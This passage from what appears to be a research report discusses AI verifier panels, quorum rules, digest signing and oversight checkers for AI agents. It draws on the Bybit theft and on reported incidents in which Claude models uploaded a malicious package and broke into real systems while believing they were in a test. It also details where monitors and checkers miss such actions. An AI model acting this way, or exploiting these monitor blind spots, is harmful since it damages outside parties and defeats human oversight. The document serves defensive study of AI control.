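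Ghanem measures a verifier's independence from the generator by dividing its miss rate on the generator's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and in the example the ratio is about 1.7. Operators should measure it separately for each kind of flaw, because a verifier might be independent of the generator on memory errors but not on access rules. They should also repeat the test whenever either model changes, and keep the test cases secret.

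Ghanem lists six things that AIs in different roles can share. The same list works for verifiers on one panel.

| What they share | What can go wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | They have the same idea of normal code | Compare data sources, and plant harmless markers in public data |
| Model ancestry | They make nearly identical errors | Compare their misses on known flaws |
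| Training methods or company | They favour work like their own | Hide who wrote the code, and compare across companies |
| Tools and instructions | One bad setting affects them all | Inspect the settings, and plant harmless test instructions |
| Method of checking | AI reviewers overlook the same unusual flaws | Compare them with conventional tools, one kind of flaw at a time |
| The standard they apply | They all enforce a mistaken policy | Have the policy's owner review it, and test harmful code that complies with it |

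Buying verifiers from different companies deals with only part of this list. Companies train their models on much of the same public code, and several may build on the same open model. McDanel points out that an attacker could release a compromised version of a popular open model, and any verifiers built from it would inherit the flaw. Ghanem's larger claim, that AIs with a common origin fail together when they write, defend and test software, is still a hypothesis, and the paper proposes an experiment but doesn't run it.

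Adding a check that isn't a language model probably helps most. For example, a program can restore the newest backup and count its records. Its result doesn't depend on whether the backup script looks normal, but it detects only failed restorations. This limitation matters less if other verifiers cover the rest. Suppose harmful proposals come in two equally common kinds, and one verifier misses 40% of the first kind and none of the second, while another does the reverse. Each misses 20% overall, but no harmful proposal gets past both. If their misses were independent, with the same overall rates, 4% of harmful proposals would get past both.

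### Giving better verifiers more weight

A simple vote counts a poor verifier as much as a good one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, describe Weaver, a system that weights verifiers by their estimated accuracy and needs hardly any correct answers to learn from:

1. It turns each verifier's score into a yes or a no, and drops verifiers that say yes or no too often.
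2. It estimates how accurate the others are from how often each pair agrees.
3. It combines their votes into a probability that an answer is correct.

It may seem impossible to estimate accuracy without knowing the right answers, but a simplified case shows how it works. Suppose half the answers are correct, and three verifiers are each equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. For a verifier that is right with probability p, let e = 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If the verifiers' errors are independent, then for verifiers 1 and 2

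2 × (their rate of agreement) − 1 = e₁ × e₂,

and likewise for the other pairs. Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 58% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 56% of the time. The three products are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.64, so e₁ is 0.8 and verifier 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for verifier 2 and 60% for verifier 3.

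Each vote then changes the odds by a factor of p / (1 − p), which is 9, 4 and 1.5 for these verifiers. If verifier 1 votes no and the other two vote yes, the odds are 9 to 6 that the answer is wrong, so the best verifier outweighs the other two.

In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and Weaver used 33 verifiers to pick one answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the model's first answer was right 42.9% of the time, its most common answer 45.5%, and Weaver's choice 72.1%. The highest possible score was 82.8%, because the other questions had no correct answer among the hundred. Across all the tests, Weaver averaged 87.7%, slightly above OpenAI's o3-mini, a much more expensive model.

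*Weaver*, a shorter account by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, reports that single verifiers judged 43–62% of answers correctly, but that when twenty or more agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The paper presents this large improvement as evidence that many weak verifiers can judge well together. Kohli's nine judges were also right 91% of the time when they were unanimous. The tasks differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but in both cases large panels that agreed were still wrong about 9% of the time.

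Weaver's estimates also depend on the verifiers' errors being independent. Suppose verifiers 2 and 3 are copies of one model that is right 60% of the time, while verifier 1 is right 90% of the time. The copies always agree, so the calculation above would rate them as perfect and verifier 1 as right only 58% of the time. Verifiers that share only some errors would also get too much weight, but the distortion would be smaller.

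Weaver's gains may not carry over to deliberate harm for two further reasons. First, Weaver chooses the best of 100 answers, whereas a multisig has to approve or reject a single script. Second, the weights would come almost entirely from harmless proposals, because harmful ones are too rare to noticeably affect the rates of agreement. A verifier could therefore get a high weight by being good at accepting ordinary code.

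Weaver's first step could make things worse because it drops verifiers that rarely approve anything when more than 80% of answers are correct. Almost all proposals to the multisig are harmless, so this rule could remove an unusually suspicious verifier, even if it were the only one to notice sabotage. The wrong answers in Weaver's tests were also honest mistakes, rather than errors deliberately chosen to exploit weaknesses the verifiers share.

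### Asking the same verifier again

A model's verdict can vary between runs, so an operator with only one suitable verifier might run it several times. Watts and Sokol tested this with six runs of the same verifier in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. If too few runs approved an answer, the generator wrote new ones until one passed.

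In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and then faced a user who insisted on a wrong answer. Checks reduced wrong final answers from 62% to 15.6% but raised the cost to 6.6 times the original. In the other test, a message tried to trick a customer service bot into revealing a password, and checks reduced unsafe replies from 22% to 3.2%. The paper gives the quorum as 4-of-6, but its formula produces the predicted rates of 15.5% and 2.2% only with a quorum of three. With a quorum of four, the formula predicts 3.7% and 0.4%.

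Watts and Sokol prove that, with well-chosen quorums, failures fall exponentially as spending on checks rises, but only if the verifiers approve some safe answer more often than every unsafe one. Suppose a verifier approves the harmful backup script in 90% of runs and the best safe script in 80%. With 100 runs and a quorum of 85, the harmful script passes about 96% of the time and the safe one about 13%. A lower quorum lets both through, and a higher one blocks the safe script first. More runs measure the verifier's approval rates more precisely, which helps if it approves the safe script more often and hurts if it approves the harmful one more often. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee their condition on approval rates when there are so many possible answers.

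They also suggest saving money by asking the verifiers one at a time and stopping once the result is certain, which works for different verifiers too. Under the 3-of-5 rule, a harmless proposal would then need about 3.2 verdicts on average instead of five.

### Choosing the approval rule

A majority rule suits steps that are easy to undo. It rejects few harmless proposals, and no single faulty verifier can stop the work. But the majority can outvote the only verifier that detected a problem. If only one of the company's three verifiers detects that the harmful script never restores a backup, the script still runs under the 2-of-3 rule. This is a particular problem for a panel of specialists, where often only one member can detect a given fault.

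Requiring unanimous approval lets any one specialist block a proposal, which is an advantage when a mistake would be irreversible. But a single false alarm also blocks a proposal, so the rule becomes impractical as the panel grows. Ten independent verifiers, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would together reject about 40% of harmless proposals.

A veto lets a chosen verifier block a proposal alone. Giving one to an ordinary verifier is a mistake. If one of the five independent verifiers could veto an approval by a 3-of-5 majority, the miss rate would be 3.6% and the false alarm rate 5.0%. Requiring four of five approvals instead would make both rates lower. A veto makes sense for a check that can detect problems the others can't. If a restoration test caught four-fifths of the 5% of bad proposals that all the verifiers miss, the lowest possible miss rate would fall to 1%, which no number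 of similar verifiers could achieve.

The system can also escalate unclear cases to a person. Suppose it runs scripts with four or more approvals, rejects those with two or fewer, and escalates those with exactly three. At 1,000 harmless proposals a day, a person would see about 21 of them. If the system escalated scripts with either three or four approvals, the person would see about 225 a day. This would catch hardly any more harmful scripts if the verifiers share a blind spot, because scripts that fool every verifier are never escalated.

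He and Yu combine these rules. Their system rejects a proposal if any verifier with a veto refuses it or if refusals reach a set number. Otherwise, it approves the proposal if enough verifiers approve, and escalates it if they don't. Their prototype has seven evaluators of five kinds. A low-risk action needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk action needs four from at least three kinds.

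In He and Yu's simulation, the prototype blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe requests. Because they chose the types of fault themselves, the result shows that the system applied its rules correctly, but it is much weaker evidence that the evaluators would recognise unfamiliar harm. They warn that evaluators that share a blind spot give less protection than the size of the quorum suggests.

For the backup company, a script that only compresses files and keeps the originals could run on a majority vote. A script that deletes backups should run only if a restoration test succeeds and the verifiers approve it. If they split on such a script, a person should decide. If the company can afford one more check, it should choose one that is unlike its existing verifiers.

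## Does the multisig run exactly what was approved?

Even a good panel of verifiers gives no protection if the multisig runs something they did not approve. A well-built multisig can run exactly the bytes the verifiers signed, but it can't establish that they read or understood them, because a valid signature proves only that somebody used a particular key to sign those bytes.

After the generator proposes a script, the operators have to freeze the code and everything it depends on, calculate its digest, show every verifier the same content, collect signatures on that digest, check the quorum, run the code with limited permissions, and record the result. If they skip any of the first six steps, the script may do something the verifiers never approved, and if they don't record the result, the company may never find out.

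### Fixing the code

A digest covers only the text that went into it. Suppose the backup script starts by downloading a restoration tool from a web address. If somebody replaces the tool after the review, the script's digest will still match, but the script will run code that nobody approved. The submission must therefore include the digest of every tool and library the script uses, and specify the script's settings and the machine it will run on. The multisig can fetch those files in advance, check them, and then run the script without a network connection.

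Approving something by name leaves a similar gap. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes a flaw in a programming tool that asked its user to approve a configuration once, then accepted any configuration with the same name. An attacker could add a harmful command to the configuration after the user had approved it. If the tool had tied the approval to a digest of the configuration, any edit would have invalidated the approval.

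Everyone also has to write and read the submission in the same way. If a settings file contains the age limit twice, one program might use the first value and another the last, so the verifiers could approve a limit of thirty days while the multisig applied three. A strict format that forbids duplicates prevents this. An extra space also changes the digest, even when the meaning stays the same. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* uses a published standard that sets the field order, number format and spacing before anyone signs.

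### Showing the verifiers what they sign

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The money was in a multisig wallet that required three of six signatures, according to Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack*.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers had altered the web page where the signers reviewed transactions. The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction the signers approved replaced the program controlling the wallet. The wallet confirmed that the transaction had enough valid signatures and made the change, and the attackers then emptied it.

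All three signatures were genuine. Requiring more signatures would probably not have helped, because the signers relied on the same page. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said all the signers saw the correct address there. They shared a blind spot, like those in the previous section, but the fault was in what they saw rather than in how they judged it.

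The signers could also have checked the transaction on their hardware wallets, the small devices that held their keys. Cyfrin reports that Zhou, who signed last, admitted to not fully checking the details there, and Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an expert who said that the signers approved blindly. Rivas and colleagues are more forgiving, noting that the important data was not human-readable and that Bybit had made a similar legitimate transaction a few weeks earlier. A safeguard that depends on people comparing unreadable data every time will eventually fail.

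AI verifiers have an advantage here because they can read the stored text directly. But a program still has to pass that text to the model, and it might cut off the end of a long file or substitute a different one. If one program serves all three verifiers, a single fault could mislead all of them. Each verifier should therefore have its own small signing program, which calculates the digest from the exact text it gives the model. If the text changed on the way, the signature won't match the stored script, and the multisig will reject it.

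### What changed after Bybit

Rivas and colleagues confirmed that Safe, which makes the wallet software, now rejects a proposed transaction unless its digest and signature match. This check would probably have exposed the mismatch at Bybit, where the altered page appears to have forwarded the original transaction with a signature for a different one. However, attackers who control the page could still display a harmless transaction while submitting a harmful one with a matching signature. CoinGape's *Safe Confirms Full Infrastructure Reset After February Bybit Hack* reports that Safe also replaced its credentials and added third-party transaction checks.

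OpenZeppelin's *Safe Hash Preview*, a tool made in response to Bybit and two other thefts, lets signers recalculate a transaction's digest before they sign. They can enter the details themselves or have the tool fetch them from Safe. Entering them by hand takes longer but is safer, since a compromised Safe service could supply the wrong details.

Other measures limit the damage when signers are fooled. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends dedicated signing machines, compulsory delays and limits on where money can go. Ackee's *A Safe Native Solution to the Bybit Hack* describes guards, programs attached to a wallet that can block transactions to unapproved destinations and check the wallet's state after a transaction.

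A blockchain can cancel a transaction that fails such a check, but a deleted file can't be recovered. The backup company would get the same protection by moving old backups to a holding area, confirming that it can still restore the database from what remains, and deleting the old files a few weeks later.

Bybit completed nine security audits within a month and adopted more than 50 new measures, according to AAP's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security*, a company press release. Those figures don't measure whether the work improved security.

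An even larger theft followed in October 2026, when the exchange Binance lost more than $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed the same North Korean group (Greig (2026), *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly (2026)) reports that nobody stole Binance's keys and that the exchange's own systems signed the attacker's transactions. Exchanges keep some money in wallets that can pay out without a person approving each payment. In that respect, Binance's wallets were closer to the present design than Bybit's, because AI verifiers would also sign automatically. In a research paper that June, Japan's financial regulator had already called for controls "that extend beyond the management of signing keys" (JFSA (2026)).

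### Guarding the keys

A generator that obtained two of the three verifiers' keys could approve its own script. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* notes that anyone who holds a blockchain key has its powers, whereas an owner can revoke an ordinary permission. Operators can keep each key inside a hardware device that signs on request but never reveals the key.

This prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. Sambrook and Sovio point out that the device cannot distinguish a request its owner intended from one an attacker caused by hiding instructions in something an AI read. Their system therefore limits which actions an AI can request and how many signatures it can get. If the operator already knows what the AI should sign, they register the digest in advance and the system rejects anything else. Otherwise, a person has to approve the request. In tests with three models, the share of hidden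 instructions that succeeded fell from 18.1% to zero.

Sambrook and Sovio also used an AI judge to check whether requests matched the user's intentions. When an attacker swapped in a different document with a plausible name, the judge approved it in all 60 trials. The judge received the document's name, size and part of its digest, but not its contents. A verifier given only this information would be just as easy to fool, so it needs the full text of every script it signs.

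### Counting the signatures

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* tested its k-of-n rule in seven scenarios, with 1,000 signed records in each.

| Signatures submitted | Signatures required | Result in all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One genuine | 1 | Accepted |
| Two genuine | 2 | Accepted |
| Three genuine | 3 | Accepted |
| One genuine | 2 | Rejected, too few signatures |
| Two genuine | 3 | Rejected, too few signatures |
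| One genuine and one forged | 2 | Rejected, invalid signature |
| One signer counted twice | 2 | Rejected, duplicate signer |

The experiment tests whether the program counts correctly. The last scenario matters because, without a check for duplicates, one compromised verifier could meet the quorum alone. But the 7,000 correct results are weaker evidence than they sound, since the program follows fixed rules and should treat every record in a scenario the same way. The program would also have accepted something harmful if two genuine signers had approved it, but none of the scenarios tested this.

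Another test shows why the multisig has to keep track of which approvals it has used. The researcher submitted the same signed record 1,000 times within a five-minute time limit. The program accepted every copy when it checked only the time, but accepted only the first when it also kept track of each record's identifier. Otherwise, someone could reuse an approval to run the backup script again after more backups had failed.

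The list of authorised signers needs protection too, because anyone who can add a key to it can add their own. In the same system, any change to the list requires a signed decision. The backup company should require more approvals for changes to the list, the quorum or the multisig's program than for an ordinary script. The transaction that Bybit's signers approved was a change of this kind, and once it went through, the attackers no longer needed the signers' approval.

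### Running the code and recording the result

A script should have only the permissions it needs. The backup script needs to read the newest backup, restore it on the spare machine and delete files more than thirty days old from one folder. It doesn't need access to the live customer database, and without that access, a command to delete the database would fail even if the verifiers overlooked it. These limits wouldn't stop the harmful version of the script, though, because the script is allowed to delete the forty-day-old backup.

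Rivas and colleagues make a similar criticism of Bybit's wallet, which could run almost any operation that its signers approved, although Bybit mainly needed it to transfer money. They suggest that a simpler wallet might have prevented the theft, partly because its signers could have more easily read what they signed.

After the script runs, the system should log the exact text, the verdicts, the signatures and the outcome. Without a log, nobody could work out which verifiers had approved a harmful script. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* protects its log by giving each entry an authentication code, calculated from a secret key, the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. In 500 trials of five kinds of tampering, such as deleting an entry from the middle, the system detected the tampering every time. Deleting the newest entries is harder to detect because the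 remaining log is still valid. To catch this, operators can regularly copy the latest authentication code to a separate system.

### Agents with no power to act

Several recent designs take the power to execute away from the AI agent but differ in what they require before an action goes ahead.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents*, the courier design from the first section, requires signed facts from independent services. In its example, an agent can release new software only if the software has passed its tests, at least two reviewers have approved it and a scan has found no serious vulnerabilities. Each signed fact expires, so the agent can't use an old one. The system also issues a signed receipt for each completed action and can require that receipt before allowing a later action. The backup company could use this to refuse any deletion without a recent receipt for a successful restoration.

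*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes a command gate. The AI chooses from a fixed list of action types and fills in the details. A program with no AI in it applies fixed rules to allow or deny the action, and another trusted program carries out allowed actions. If the gate works correctly and can't be bypassed, nothing the AI writes can cause a forbidden action. Bhattarai and Vu say this guarantees that actions are authorised, not that they are safe. An AI with permission to send emails could still send a harmful one.

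Threshold governance, as in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, relies on signatures from people. The present design replaces those people with AI verifiers.

| Design | What allows an action | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional attestation | Signed facts and a fixed rule | Whether the signed facts are true |
| Command gate | A fixed rule for each type of action | Whether an allowed action is harmless |
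| Threshold governance | Signatures from enough people | Whether those people judged well |

The command gate is the hardest of the three to fool, but it doesn't suit a generator whose job is to write new code. If one of the allowed actions is "run this script", the gate can't judge what the script does. The company could instead define a narrower action, "delete this backup", and allow it only if another backup has passed a restoration test that day. For routine deletions, this is probably better than asking verifiers to judge a new script each time, and it lets them concentrate on work that no fixed rule covers.

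### Requirements that change before anyone signs

Signatures also can't correct a mistake made before signing. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one AI reads a user's request and passes instructions to other AIs. Each of these proposes part of a decision, and a final AI combines the parts. A requirement can disappear or change along the way. To prevent this, the first AI lists each requirement as an exact quotation from the request, together with a rule that a program can check. A trusted program signs the list and later checks the final decision against it.

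With the small model Qwen3-8B, 69.4% of attacked runs without signed lists ended in a decision that broke a requirement. Signed lists reduced that share to 9.0%. No attempt to alter a signed list in transit succeeded. The researchers then tried an attack before the signing stage, using a single hostile line.

| Model | Requirement broken, no attack | Requirement broken, attack before signing |
|---|---|---|
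| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In every run where the attack led to a broken requirement, the list was already wrong when the program signed it. A stricter check before signing stopped all of these attacks, but also rejected 11% to 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. This is a best-case result, because Chen and colleagues based the check's word lists on the wording of their own attacks.

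The backup company could have the same problem if an AI summarised its policy for the verifiers. "Never delete the last usable backup" might become "always keep a recent backup". The verifiers could then correctly conclude that the harmful script complied with the summary, and every signature would be valid. The verifiers should receive the original policy and the employee's request word for word, and the digest they sign should cover both.

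### Where judgment is still needed

Automated checks can reliably stop altered scripts, forged signatures and reused approvals. They work just as well when the generator is far more capable than the approvers, because greater capability doesn't help it forge a signature. But a more capable generator may be better at finding a bug in the multisig, so the multisig's program should be short and the generator should have no part in writing or maintaining it.

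It takes judgment to decide whether a script will do what it appears to do and whether the policy requires the right thing. Operators can sometimes replace a judgment with a test, such as restoring the newest backup. But they can't use a test to decide which of two imperfect backups the policy should protect, so the people who write the policy have to choose before the generator proposes deleting either.

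## Can each step be judged on its own and in time?

Verifiers can judge many steps on their own, but some harm comes only from several steps together, or depends on facts that the code doesn't show. Giving the verifiers more to read helps with both problems but makes each approval slower and more expensive. A reasonable compromise is to check reversible steps quickly and save the thorough review for steps that can't be undone.

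### A command, a script or a plan

The design doesn't specify how much a single step contains. In the backup example, the generator could submit one command at a time, a whole script, or a plan for managing storage over the next month.

| Unit | What verifiers can judge easily | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| One command | Its immediate effect | Its purpose, and its effect together with other commands |
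| One script or file change | Whether its parts fit together | Other changes that it depends on |
| A whole plan | Whether the goal and approach are acceptable | Mistakes in code that the generator hasn't written yet |

The smallest unit that makes sense to judge is whatever produces an effect. If an agent joins several commands into a chain, Anthropic's checker for Claude Code treats the chain as one action. If the agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the checker judges the contents of the script, because the command that starts it reveals very little about what the script does.

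People seem to pay more attention to larger units of work. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. This suggests that people think before they approve a plan. It doesn't prove that reviewing plans catches more harm, since most single actions are routine and people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

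The verifiers still need to check each script after approving a plan, because a good plan can lead to a bad script. They could approve the plan once and compare each script with it. A script that does something the plan doesn't mention would deserve a closer look, even if it seemed harmless.

### Harm that no single step contains

Suppose the company has only two usable backups left, Monday's and Tuesday's. The generator submits one script that deletes Monday's backup and another that deletes Tuesday's. The policy permits either deletion, because the other backup would remain. If the verifiers judge both scripts before either runs, they can correctly approve each one, and the company will lose both backups when the scripts run.

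The multisig can prevent this by running one deletion at a time. Whenever a script changes the set of backups, the multisig should also cancel any unused approvals that relied on the old set.

Other combinations are harder to notice because none of the steps deletes anything. For example, one script pauses the nightly backup while an engineer repairs a disk. A few days later, another script sets the storage system to delete backups once they are seven days old. Both are ordinary maintenance, but if nobody restarts the nightly backup, the storage system will soon delete every backup. A verifier that reads only the second script has no reason to reject it.

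*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) discusses actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". It recommends layers of limits on total damage, such as restricted network access and spending caps. The backup company could use a program to block any change that would leave fewer than three restorable backups, whichever steps led to it. This works well for harm that the company knows in advance how to measure, but it won't catch harmful combinations of steps that nobody has thought of.

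### How much history should a verifier see?

A verifier that saw the full history could connect the paused backup with the seven-day rule, but it would have to read much more. If each step adds 500 tokens to the record, a verifier that rereads the whole record at every step reads about 10 million tokens over 200 steps, compared with 100,000 for one that reads only the current step. Reusing earlier processing reduces the computation, but using the full record still takes more than checking each step alone.

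History can also mislead a verifier. Anthropic's checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the checker into a bad decision. Adding both the explanations and the tool output made the checker worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions. A version that saw only the actions missed the fewest violations, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

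So the useful history seems to be a record of what people requested and what the generator did. Only one of the company's three verifiers needs to read all of it, if that verifier can veto steps that conflict with earlier ones.

But if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, a checker that doesn't see the output can't tell whether the agent looked up the right job or made up its name. The checker needs some facts about the outside world, preferably from a source that the agent doesn't control.

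### The same command on a real system

The same code for breaking into a server can be the correct answer in a security exercise and a crime outside it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models mistook real servers for part of an exercise. Each model was taking a test in which it had to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

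In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, and the model used these to enter a security company's live database. During the attack, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation.

The evidence that the model was dealing with real systems was fairly clear. Anthropic later took the responses the model had received from outside systems and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only 1% of its actions. In this case, the model judged better without the history, which included its own earlier reasoning.

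The agent's reasoning also misled another AI. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews an agent's record afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in this incident when it could see the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. This is a strong reason to withhold the generator's account of its own situation from at least some of the verifiers.

Verifiers may also accept a false premise from the operators. Anthropic tested whether its Claude Code checker would have blocked the actions in three of the incidents:

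| Model | What it did | Actions the checker would have refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded the malicious package | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | 55% |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated system while looking for its target | 7% |

The third run looked much like an ordinary exercise, and the checker had instructions not to block what an exercise was meant to involve. Anthropic thinks this may explain the low figure.

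A low refusal rate can still be useful if the system counts refusals. The research model's run lasted more than 1,200 actions. If the 7% had been spread evenly across the run, the model would have reached Claude Code's limit of twenty refusals after about 290 actions. A person could then have noticed the problem, though possibly after some of the harm was done.

A clear fact supplied from outside can change a model's decision. In reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic added a line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet. With that line, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Weaker hints, such as realistic security certificates, had made the model more likely to admit that the target might be real but had not made it stop.

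Claude Code already supplies some facts of this kind. Before running a command that could discard a programmer's unsaved changes, it sends Anthropic's checker a report of which changes exist. Similarly, at the backup company, a program that the generator can't alter could give the checker an up-to-date list of the backups that have passed a restoration test.

### AI approvers already in use

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several test results for the AI reviewers in Claude Code and Codex, and Anthropic later added a test with attacks designed by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

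| Tool | Test | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | Apollo's attacks, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% |
| Codex | Artificial cases of an agent overstepping its instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex | Artificial attacks through hidden instructions | 0.7% |
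| Codex | Difficult cases, each with a series of actions | 3.9% |

The last test counted a success if the reviewer refused any action in the series. Harm that takes several suspicious steps gives a verifier several chances to catch it. If a verifier had a 40% chance of missing each such step, independently of the others, four in a row would get past it only 2.6% of the time. Smaller steps can therefore help, but only when some of them look wrong on their own.

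An outside test had a much worse result. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the checker missed 81% of actions that went beyond the user's authorisation (115 of 142) and blocked 20% of acceptable ones (22 of 111). The testers varied how clear the requests were, how much they could affect and how risky the setting was.

Unclear requests probably explain some of the difference. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Similarly, an employee who asks for more storage space hasn't agreed to lose backups, so the written policy has to specify whether the agent may delete them.

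Both companies limit delay and cost partly by leaving many actions unchecked. Claude Code lets an agent read files and edit those inside its project without a check. For most other actions, the first stage of Anthropic's two-stage checker keeps the delay short by producing only one token. Anthropic says the extra token use is small, and it stopped charging most subscribers for it in August 2026.

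Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits what it can affect, and OpenAI's reviewer checks only actions that would reach outside the sandbox. OpenAI says sessions stop for a person's approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

The full design would be slower because verifiers have to approve every step. But the verifiers can work at the same time, and the multisig can run a script as soon as it has enough signatures. If the second signature for each step arrives after two seconds, a 200-step task takes about seven minutes longer. That is acceptable for an overnight job but annoying for an employee who is waiting.

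### Two hundred steps in a row

False alarms accumulate over a long task. If f is the false alarm rate per step and the steps are independent, the chance that a harmless task with n steps gets at least one refusal is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

The table shows the results for 200 steps. Two of the rates come from the panel of five independent verifiers described in the earlier discussion of quorums.

| False alarm rate per step | Harmless tasks with at least one refusal | Average refusals per task |
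|---|---|---|
| 0.026% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.12% (3-of-5 rule) | 21% | 0.2 |
| 0.5% | 63% | 1 |
| 2.3% (4-of-5 rule) | 99% | 4.5 |

Under the 4-of-5 rule, almost every long task would have at least one proposal refused, even though the rule looked like a good compromise for a single proposal. An operator might therefore use the rule only for the few steps that could do serious damage.

Most refusals don't have to stop the task, because the generator can try another approach. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of being refused, the chance that any of 200 steps would be refused three times in a row would be about 1 in 40,000. Retries aren't really independent, though, because the verifiers may misunderstand a step that the task needs and refuse every version of it. A person then has to step in.

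Larger steps mean fewer chances for a false alarm. If the generator grouped the same work into 20 scripts and the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.5% per script, only about 10% of tasks would get a refusal. But the rate would probably rise, since a longer script gives the verifiers more to object to.

### Adjusting caution after each mistake

Operators don't have to fix the verifiers' strictness in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a method that becomes stricter after harm and more lenient after harmless steps. At each step:

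1. The generator offers several possible actions and gives each a score U for usefulness. One of them is a cautious default, such as doing nothing.
2. Each verifier scores every action. An action's penalty, Δ, is the sum of the differences between the verifiers' scores for it and their scores for the default.
3. The system runs the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where λ is the current level of caution.
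4. The system observes the harm, ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. It then adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the operators' target for the harm rate and η controls the size of the adjustment.

With a target of 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful action.

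After T steps, the share of harmful actions is at most

α + ((λ_max − λ₀)/η + 1) / T,

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ_max is a level at which the system always chooses the default. At λ_max the system does no harm, so λ has to fall again. It can therefore never rise above λ_max + η. Each harmful action pushes λ up, and too many of them would take it past that ceiling.

Suppose λ₀ is 0 and λ_max is 3. With the same target and η, the bound is 8.7% after 300 steps and 5.4% after 3,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses.

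The guarantee depends on three conditions that may be hard to meet:

- **The default must be harmless.**
- **At least one verifier must score each other action differently from the default.** If every verifier gave a harmful script the same score as doing nothing, its penalty would be zero and no level of caution would stop it.
- **The system must find out whether an action did harm.** The bound allows for delays but gets weaker. If the company runs 1,000 steps a day and discovers harm 30 days later, the delay adds up to 30,000/T. It would take more than eight years for that term to fall to one percentage point.

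Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort. For about half the problems, the researchers told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough solution. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the solutions, and each copy also saw four random files from the project.

| Method | Harmful solutions chosen | Problems solved |
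|---|---|---|
| Always choose the minimal solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always choose the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rate stayed close to the target. In another test, the share of problems with a harmful solution jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. The method kept the harm rate within about two percentage points of its target, while an adjustable majority vote let it go well above.

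But the improvement over always choosing the minimal solution was small. With a 5% target, the system solved seven more problems but chose 15 harmful solutions. The experiment also guaranteed that the two less thorough solutions were harmless, whereas an untrustworthy generator could hide something harmful in all three.

The method suits frequent mistakes that the company can detect and repair. It would be a bad way to protect the last usable backup, because it becomes less cautious the longer nothing goes wrong. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

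### Who decides when to ask?

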